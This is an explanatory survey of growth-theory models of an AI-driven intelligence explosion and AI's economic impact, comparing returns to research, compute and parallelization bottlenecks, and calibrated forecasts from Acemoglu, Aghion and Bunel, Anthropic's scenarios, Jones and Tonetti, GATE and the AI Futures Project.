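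The starting speed matters as much as r. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all the research, companies could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. If this made the first doubling take one month instead of twelve, every time in the table would shrink twelvefold. Even with r at 0.8, software would then improve a thousandfold in about two years before progress became very slow. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the initial speed-up and the distance to the physical limits of software as separate quantities alongside r.

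Erdil and Besiroglu used a λ/β of only 0.32 for the economy as a whole, so an explosion in software requires AI research to have much better returns than research in general. Eth and Davidson think it probably does, and a later section examines their evidence.

People also call all this "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by the phrase. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from a group that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, and some only when AI works without people. Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and the r = 0.8 row in the table would also count, although progress there keeps slowing down.

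### Experiments as a second input

AI researchers have to run experiments as well as think. Experiments need research compute, the chips set aside for testing ideas rather than training the model that a company will release. Software improvements can multiply the AI researchers, but if the number of chips is fixed, a million researchers may end up waiting for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add research compute to the model. If C is research compute and L is the number of researchers, human and AI, research effort is

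R = (γ C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ measures how important compute is to research, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, ideas eventually need a large test that no amount of thought can replace. When C is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, the condition for an explosion depends on σ.

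| σ between compute and researchers | Condition for an explosion | Required r, if β is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β | above 1/(1−γ) |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | none is high enough |

When σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in step with the number of researchers, so the condition is the same as before. When σ is 1, research effort is R = C^γ L^(1−γ), so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles effort. The condition is then stricter. If compute's weight, γ, is 0.3, r has to be above 1.43.

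If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit when compute is fixed. Suppose σ and γ are both 0.5 and research effort starts at 1, with one unit each of compute and researchers. Adding infinitely many researchers would then raise effort only to 2. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, this gain disappears by the time technology has improved 2.3-fold, because ideas are then twice as hard to find. Progress keeps slowing after that. An explosion would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then already be enough for an explosion.

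Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by pointing out that better algorithms have, in the past, reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. If a doubling of A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the chips can run, research effort doubles whatever σ is. Compute is then no longer a bottleneck, and the condition is again λ > β.

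Whether this answer works depends on what counts as an experiment. With better algorithms, testing an idea on a model as good as last year's takes less compute. But some ideas may need to be tested on a model close to the best available, and better algorithms also improve the best model. In a second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu measure research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, which is the ratio of research compute to the compute used for training the leading model. Better algorithms raise both by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same and the ceiling remains. The two versions also give estimates of σ on opposite sides of 1, which a later section discusses.

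The time needed to train a new model is another obstacle, since a company cannot release a better model every week if each one takes three months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms can shorten training. However, a company that uses its efficiency gains to finish sooner cannot also use them to train a more capable model.

An acceleration could also fizzle out because data runs short, because there are too few chips to run the AI researchers, or because AI gets much better at finding algorithms but not at other things. METR lists all of these possibilities but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

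### Limits on working in parallel

In the idea production function, a λ below 1 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each change before starting on the next.

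AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not make any single run finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, read each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise this ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, r determines the outcome as before. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an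 explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

AI workers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. This might raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once, when AI first takes over the research. Copies of one model also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

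Nobody has a good estimate of how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size beyond which extra agents stop helping. The time is fixed because the problem itself gets harder over a longer period, which would look the same as agents getting in each other's way.

### Capability and efficiency

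The simple model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. The model has the same problem when it assumes that enough copies of a mediocre AI can replace a better one.

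Tadepalli replaces the single quantity with the weak-link model from growth theory and applies it to the tasks of AI research. AI can do some of these tasks and only people can do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. Technology improves both AI's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency, which is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Efficiency includes quality, so an AI that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient.

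Suppose a 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. An explosion then requires both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

When η is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. The capability condition is new. The smaller of the two ratios determines how progress changes in the long run.

Efficiency gains alone cannot keep research accelerating because people must still do some of the tasks. If AI can do 90% of the work and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort to only 100 times what people could do alone. The same ceiling applies to an economy in which 10% of tasks still need people and displaced workers can move to them. A hundredfold increase is enormous, but it happens only once, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

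Greater capability alone can't make AI research keep speeding itself up, because the number of chips is fixed. A company might have 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If its AI learns to do more kinds of task without becoming more efficient, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks, and its total effort never exceeds that of 2,000 researchers.

With λ = η = 1 and β = 0.83, each doubling of technology in the simple model takes 11% less time than the one before. If σ is 0.5, progress speeds up only if AI capability rises fast enough to cut the human-only share of research tasks by more than 25% per doubling. If the share falls by 29%, progress eventually speeds up exactly as in the simple model. If it falls by only 19%, each doubling eventually takes about 18% longer than the one before, even though efficiency is improving just as quickly. If σ is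 0.3, the share has to fall by more than 33% per doubling for progress to speed up.

Tadepalli finds that an explosion is possible with σ below 1, while Whitfill and Wu find that it is practically impossible. The results are compatible because Tadepalli's σ describes how well one research task can replace another, while Whitfill and Wu's describes how well researchers can replace chips. In Tadepalli's model, the scarce input is human labour, and AI keeps taking over the tasks that need it, so the limit on research keeps rising. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the scarce input is compute for experiments, which remains equally important however good the AI gets.

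Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiments. It includes only the chips that run AI researchers, and Tadepalli lists experiment compute among the biggest potential bottlenecks it omits. A company could therefore meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still hit Whitfill and Wu's ceiling. To avoid that ceiling, the company would need AI to make experiments less necessary, by predicting their results or learning the same things from much smaller ones. Neither model includes this possibility.

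Two other omissions could make Tadepalli's model understate how much AI speeds up research. The model always leaves some research tasks to people, so it does not cover complete automation. It also treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue as only more efficient at that one task, although good judgement might make all the other work more productive. Even without these omissions, the conditions would not settle much by themselves, because Tadepalli's own calibration puts the efficiency ratio very close to 1.

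### From better software to more factories

A software intelligence explosion would rapidly increase AI capability, but it would not necessarily increase economic output as quickly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that infinitely productive software of today's kind would raise US output by only 1 or 2%. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines, but that automating research alone might not be. Better software can lead to explosive economic growth only if AI is also used in physical production.

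In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) first describe a "technology explosion", in which AI that can replace human researchers works on science and engineering generally. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. They put this growth into the idea production function with economy-wide values of λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which imply an r of just 0.31. The decade still produces more than 300 years' worth of technological progress at recent rates. The low r does not prevent this because they assume a growth rate for research effort based on trends in AI, and that rate does not depend on A.

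The figure of 300 years depends heavily on the assumption that λ stays at 0.75 however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different rule in a footnote that credits Trammell. Under this rule, progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. When research effort has grown ten-million-fold by the end of the decade, TFP growth has risen from 1.5% to about 20% a year, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this rule.

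MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for laboratories, equipment and physical work, which they give a weight of 0.3 in research. If these inputs stayed fixed, AI effort would have to grow about 43% faster to sustain the same pace. This calculation assumes that σ between thinking and physical inputs is exactly 1. If σ were below 1, fixed laboratories would eventually cap research, just as fixed chips do in Whitfill and Wu's model. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that fields such as mathematics hardly need laboratories.

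The next step is an "industrial explosion". Better AI would control robots more skilfully, and mass production would make them cheaper. Once robots can do nearly all physical work, factories can make the parts for more factories without waiting for human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to start gradually because people would have to build the early robots.

They illustrate the speed with a factory that can build a copy of itself in two years. If three-quarters of the factories are making more factories at any time, the total grows by 75% every two years, or 32% a year, which is just past the usual threshold for explosive growth. The total then doubles about every two and a half years. In another of their calculations, which gives a faster result, a $100,000 robot that works around the clock does the work of five people earning $50,000 each. After $25,000 a year for power and upkeep,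 it would pay for itself in under six months. But this values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful, so it is a better guide to how keen firms would be to buy the first robots than to how fast the number of robots could keep doubling.

They cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as proof that faster growth is physically possible. They also think that natural resources would not stop the process early. Solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use now. The panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits, so miners would have to extract it from rock containing much less copper. If output and energy use rose together and doubled every two and a half years, both would grow 100-fold in about 17 years.

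All these figures are for physical production, which MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish from GDP. If factory goods became very cheap, their share of spending could shrink, as food's did.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) find this part of the argument much less developed than the part about software. They think it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But many people also assume that near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology would follow within a year or two, and almost nobody has worked out how hard these are to build. Denain and Ho consider the fruit fly comparison weak evidence because nobody knows whether it carries over to machines.

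Denain and Ho would like researchers to pick a technology, specify the number and capability of AI workers, and then estimate how long development would take. Such estimates can succeed long before anyone can build the technology. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Denain and Ho know of only one public example for AI, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double within weeks.

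Robots also need data to learn from, and Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* objects that a computer cannot learn from data that does not exist, however good its algorithms are. Aschenbrenner's answer is to send out robots to collect the data. This is somewhat circular, because the data is needed to train robots that can cope with unfamiliar places. The lack of data would not stop an industrial explosion, but it is another reason to expect a slow start.

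*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the software loop and the factory loop together, as a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback between sectors and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for together outweigh diminishing returns.

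Suppose, as a simplified example, that AI does the research on both software and chips, and that the amount of AI research is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance. If r is 0.8 for software and 0.4 for chips, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would. Doubling research effort can sustain the same rate of progress when software is 2^0.8 times as good and chips are 2^0.4 times as good. Those improvements together multiply research effort by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, which is more than the doubling needed to keep progress steady.

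In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks between tasks do not prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough, a requirement similar to Tadepalli's capability condition. An r below 1 for software therefore rules out only an explosion on fixed chips. A slower explosion could still happen, at a pace that depends on how quickly companies can design new chips, build factories to make them and connect them to power.

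## Forecasts from calibrated models

Growth theory shows which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but it gives no dates. To get dates, a modeller has to calibrate a model by choosing a number for each assumption from data, earlier studies or judgement. Calibrated models of AI give results ranging from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year to world growth of 23% in 2027. The modellers disagree more about how much work AI will do, and how soon, than about how an economy works.

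### Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up small improvements across an economy. When a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by the task's share of GDP times the fraction of its cost that firms save. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1%. For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

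TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks AI could help with × share of those tasks where using AI pays × saving in labour costs × labour's share of total costs.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
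| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

With Acemoglu's numbers, firms use AI for tasks worth 20% × 23% = 4.6% of GDP. These tasks become 27% × 53.5% = 14.4% cheaper, which gives a total gain of 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%. Some articles quote 0.71%, which uses a labour share of 57% instead of 53.5%. Acemoglu treats 0.66% as a maximum because the experiments behind it tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brings the gain below 0.53%.

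The 23% comes from a study of computer vision and is the share of visual tasks in which US firms would save money by switching to AI at current prices. Keeping that share fixed for ten years assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel make the clearly better assumption that computing costs will keep falling by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

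Aghion and Bunel have weaker support for the 60%, which makes the largest difference. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that rated individual tasks by whether a language model could save a lot of time on them. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities people need for their jobs. It measures a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP.

Acemoglu estimates the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel add a third, in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was so narrow.

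Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year, the same as Acemoglu, when every input is at the low end of the published estimates, and 1.24 when every input is at the high end. They also compare AI with electricity, which raised European productivity growth by 1.3 points a year in the 1920s, and with information technology, which raised American productivity growth by 0.8 points between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. These figures are for output per worker, which usually rises faster than TFP, so they fit the estimate of 0.68 reasonably well. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?*, which adds likely adoption rates and the links between industries, gets a result between those of the two papers.

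Both papers treat AI as a one-time improvement. Once every firm that can profit from AI has adopted it, output is 0.66% or 6.8% higher than it would have been without AI, depending on the paper, and growth returns to its old rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this kind of technology to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everybody had one. They call AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

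Neither estimate includes AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the biggest fault in Acemoglu's paper, because even a moderate shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel describe their own estimate as a lower bound for the same reason, but add that a few dominant suppliers of data and computing power could hold growth back.

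### The Anthropic scenarios

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios use almost the same formula. Korinek and colleagues multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people use it, the productivity gain on each task, and labour's 60% share of income. They measure the gain in logarithms, which makes little difference for small improvements but counts large ones more fully.

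| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
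| GDP growth | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The mid-2026 values come mostly from data. The 14% reflects which tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for at work. The 10% is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of US firms reported using AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because a firm that uses AI uses it for only some of its work. The 2030 values are assumptions. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own numbers.

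In the extreme scenario, the product of the first two inputs and the gain per task grows 38-fold in three and a half years, compared with about threefold in the modest scenario. Most of the increase comes late, which is why an economy only 32% larger than it would have been can have grown by 15.4% in the twelve months up to January 2030.

GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because automation also attracts investment. AI needs computers and data centres, and the extreme scenario's capital stock ends up 56% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume this capital arrives faster than past saving rates would allow, since companies can finance data centres on world markets and build them in a year or two.

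Their σ of 0.5 has little to do with the result. Let x be the part of GDP that goes to labour in the tasks where people use AI, and let a be the logarithm of the productivity gain. In the weak-link model, TFP then rises by a factor of

(1 − x + x e^(−(1−σ)a))^(−1/(1−σ)).

In the extreme scenario, x is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and a is 0.8. The table below shows the TFP gain by 2030 for other values of σ.

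| σ | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22% |

Raising σ from Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 to 1, at which weak links disappear, increases the gain in the extreme scenario by about a quarter, whereas moving from the modest to the extreme scenario increases the gain nearly twentyfold. Weak links become decisive only once AI does most tasks or becomes vastly better at them, and neither happens by 2030 in any of these scenarios.

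Faster research contributes very little. In the extreme scenario, it makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. One reason is that λ is 1 and β is 3.1, so the returns to research (r) are only 0.32. Another is that research in the model still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues also leave out any feedback from new ideas to better AI. They say that the assumed productivity gains already include any gains from AI systems improving AI systems, so the model can't be used to judge how important self-improvement is. They call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

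In the extreme scenario, the economy booms but unemployment rises to 11.9% overall and 17.9% among people from cognitive jobs, because an office worker can't quickly become a nurse or an electrician. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher. Total labour income hardly changes, but income from capital rises by 81%.

Growth of 15% could not last long in this model. Cognitive jobs make up 62% of employment, and AI does nearly half of that work by 2030. After a few more years at that pace, there would be little left to automate without robots, which Korinek and colleagues exclude. This is the main reason their scenarios stop in 2030.

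### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Korinek and colleagues choose how much work AI does, while Jones and Tonetti calculate it within their model. In that model, firms hand a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people, research improves the machines, and a richer economy funds more research. The model therefore requires an estimate of how fast machines have improved in the past, which no statistical agency records task by task.

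To fill the gap, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in an industry over the past century and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. These shares are consistent with the income that went to the owners of machines only if machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the computer industry, the difference was at least 9.5 points a year.

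One simulation uses 3.6 points for the whole economy, which assumes that AI continues the past trend in automation. The other uses 9.5 points, which assumes that every industry improves like the computer industry. Both set σ to 0.3, λ to 1 and β to 3, which makes r one-third, and both assume that people get 0.5% better each year at the tasks they do.

The paper warns that its numbers may change, and they have. In the March 2026 version, growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past automation. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, have somewhat higher numbers.

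| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues past automation: income in 2060, compared with trend | +13% | +15% |
| Whole economy like computers: growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written in July, describes a version of the paper with the same 13% for 2040 and a σ of 0.2. A lower σ makes bottlenecks worse, so the faster growth must come from other changes to the calibration. Jones's February slides differed in the opposite direction, with income 19% above trend in 2060 in the slow case. None of these revisions is large compared with the gap between the two simulations.

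Jones and Tonetti run both simulations for each of their three long-run outcomes: full automation, a permanent human share of tasks (3% here) and a human share that shrinks towards zero. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If the economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The choice of long-run outcome matters a great deal to theorists but has almost no effect on a forecast for the next decade.

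The fast simulation is better read as a thought experiment than as a forecast. It starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, about twice the actual US rate, because it assumes that machines everywhere were already improving as fast as computers.

The slow simulation relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation has been half as fast as those estimates imply, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. There would then be almost no evidence that automation drove past growth, and almost no reason to expect more automation to speed growth up.

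The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that Jones and Tonetti's growth forecast is too low. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show the effects of AI that learns many kinds of task. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and says that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce it if general-purpose robots arrived around 2030. The blogger also says that the model's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low σ rather than from slow automation. But the March paper uses the same σ in both simulations, and growth in 2040 still rises from a little over 2% to almost 10% when machines improve faster.

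### Models that start from computing power

Unlike these models, Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 starts with an estimate of how much computing power AI needs. It multiplies the computing power used to train an AI system by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute", and assumes that a system trained with more of it can do a larger share of cognitive tasks. Davidson's central guess was that training a system to do all of them would take about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and the growing economy pays for larger training runs.

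Davidson measured takeoff by capability, as the time between AI being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to perform all of them, and gave roughly even odds that this would take less than three years. The model described how AI speeds up AI research, which in turn improves AI, in enough detail for others to criticise and rebuild it. Its weakest part was the amount of computation needed to train AI that could perform every task, which nobody could estimate to within several powers of ten.

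Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) has a similar loop, but its investors decide how much to spend on AI based on the profits they expect. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the standard settings, world growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of all economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do 50 to 70% of them.

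GATE includes weak links. Its substitution parameter ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of 1/(1 − ρ) = 0.61. If AI became infinitely productive at 30% of labour tasks and the displaced workers moved to the other 70%, total labour input would rise by a factor of (1/0.7)^(1/(1−0.61)), or about 2.5. If capital kept pace, output could grow at 20% a year for about five years before reaching this ceiling. Early automation can therefore produce a burst of very fast growth despite weak links, but sustaining that growth requires AI to keep taking over new tasks.

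Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, so they tried to slow growth in the model by adding three assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors face a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

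Investment is harder to explain. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and in GATE the prospect of AI earning much of this justifies investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was promised $500 billion over several years. Assuming lower private returns and uncertain investors reduces GATE's figure to about 15% of world output, which is still far more than anyone is spending.

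Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is also evidence against the model's dates. GATE's early growth depends on this spending to build an enormous digital workforce, so a world that spends much less will automate work later.

GATE also leaves out the robots needed for physical work and the time firms take to adopt AI, which makes its forecast takeoff too fast. But it has no growth in total factor productivity and no software intelligence explosion, which may make the takeoff too slow. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither sceptics of explosive growth nor believers in it have good grounds for confidence. They find confident sceptics more puzzling, because adding AI to a fairly standard economic model usually produced a large acceleration in growth.

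### The model behind "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates coding in early 2027 and then all of AI research, and superhuman AI follows within months. The group has since replaced the models behind the scenario. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. AI first automates coding, and then research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. An intelligence explosion may follow as the third stage.

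The coding stage ends with the arrival of an "Automated Coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when this would happen. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The forecasters judged what horizon an Automated Coder would need, then calculated the effective compute required to reach it.

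A simplified example shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose today's AI has a time horizon of 20 working hours and the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |

After that, research taste becomes important because automated coding can't by itself overcome a shortage of chips for experiments. If AI chooses better experiments, the company learns more from the same chips. The model therefore includes one of the ways around fixed research compute that Whitfill and Wu's and Tadepalli's models leave out. Progress then accelerates only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. There is little data on how fast AI's research taste improves, so the model relies more on judgement for this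 stage than for the coding stage.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. After the new model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029, well after the date in "AI 2027". Three months later it was mid-2028, and another forecaster in the group had moved by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again. AI Futures Project reported that it had improved its modelling and evidence by then. The two new kinds of evidence were revenue and uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it.

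All these dates are for AI capability. The group has also written about economic output. In "AI 2040: Plan A", its proposal for governing the arrival of advanced AI, the economy grows by 50% in 2032. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both this growth rate and the rapid diffusion of AI that drives it.

The Anthropic scenarios suggest how much diffusion could matter. Suppose AI can do all cognitive work well before 2030, but by 2030 people use it for only 20% of that work, the same rate as in the modest scenario. Cognitive work makes up 62% of all tasks, so AI would be doing 62% × 20% = 12% of them, the same share as in the substantial scenario. With that scenario's productivity gain per task, growth would be around 5%. Superhuman AI could therefore coexist with 5% growth, at least until AI systems found ways to speed up their own adoption.

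### The models compared

AI does 30% of tasks in both Aghion and Bunel's estimate and the extreme Anthropic scenario. Yet it adds 0.7 percentage points to yearly TFP growth in Aghion and Bunel's estimate and 13.4 points to yearly GDP growth in the Anthropic scenario. The Anthropic scenario has a larger productivity gain per task, which doubles the total TFP gain. It also concentrates that gain in a few years, mostly toward the end of them, which makes the increase in yearly TFP growth nearly five times larger again. Investment then roughly doubles the effect, because it raises GDP growth but isn't counted in TFP growth.

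GATE belongs to the other camp, but with the same 30% of tasks automated, its growth rate is above 20%, not very far from the extreme scenario's 15%. Economists who use σ = 0.5 and an r of one-third can get nearly the same answer as Epoch AI if they assume the same amount of automation. Research matters far more in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, where feedback between software, hardware and the rest of the economy produces a singularity within six years. No model in the table below fully includes that feedback.

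| Model | Work done by AI or other machines | σ between tasks | Returns to research (r) | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI does 5% of tasks after ten years | not used | left out | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI does 30% after ten years | not used | left out | 0.7 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI does 4% by 2030 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.4% in 2030 |
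| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI does 12% by 2030 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 5.4% in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does 30% by 2030 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 15.4% in 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti (March), past continues | Machines take over 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 0.3 | 0.33 | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti (March), like computers | Machines take over 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 0.3 | 0.33 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
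| GATE, standard settings | AI can do 30% | 0.61 | AI research only | above 20% |
| GATE, slowed down | AI can do 40% | 0.61, and workers can't move | AI research only | 12% |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in early 2026) | not used for output | AI research only | none given by the model |

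## Data on the returns to research

Korinek and colleagues set the returns to research, r, at about one-third, as do Jones and Tonetti. A software intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1. The one-third figure comes from decades of data on the US economy, while the evidence that software might be different covers little more than ten years and comes from chess programs, image recognition and language models.

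### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split technological growth into two factors:

growth rate of A = research productivity × number of researchers.

Many growth models assumed that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same rate forever. Bloom, Charles Jones (who later developed the weak-link model with Tonetti) and their colleagues tested this by dividing growth rates by research effort. For the economy as a whole, they measured effort by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

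The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for almost half a century, or grown by about 35% a year. But a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by 6.8% a year. It has fallen by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on treating cancer and heart disease.

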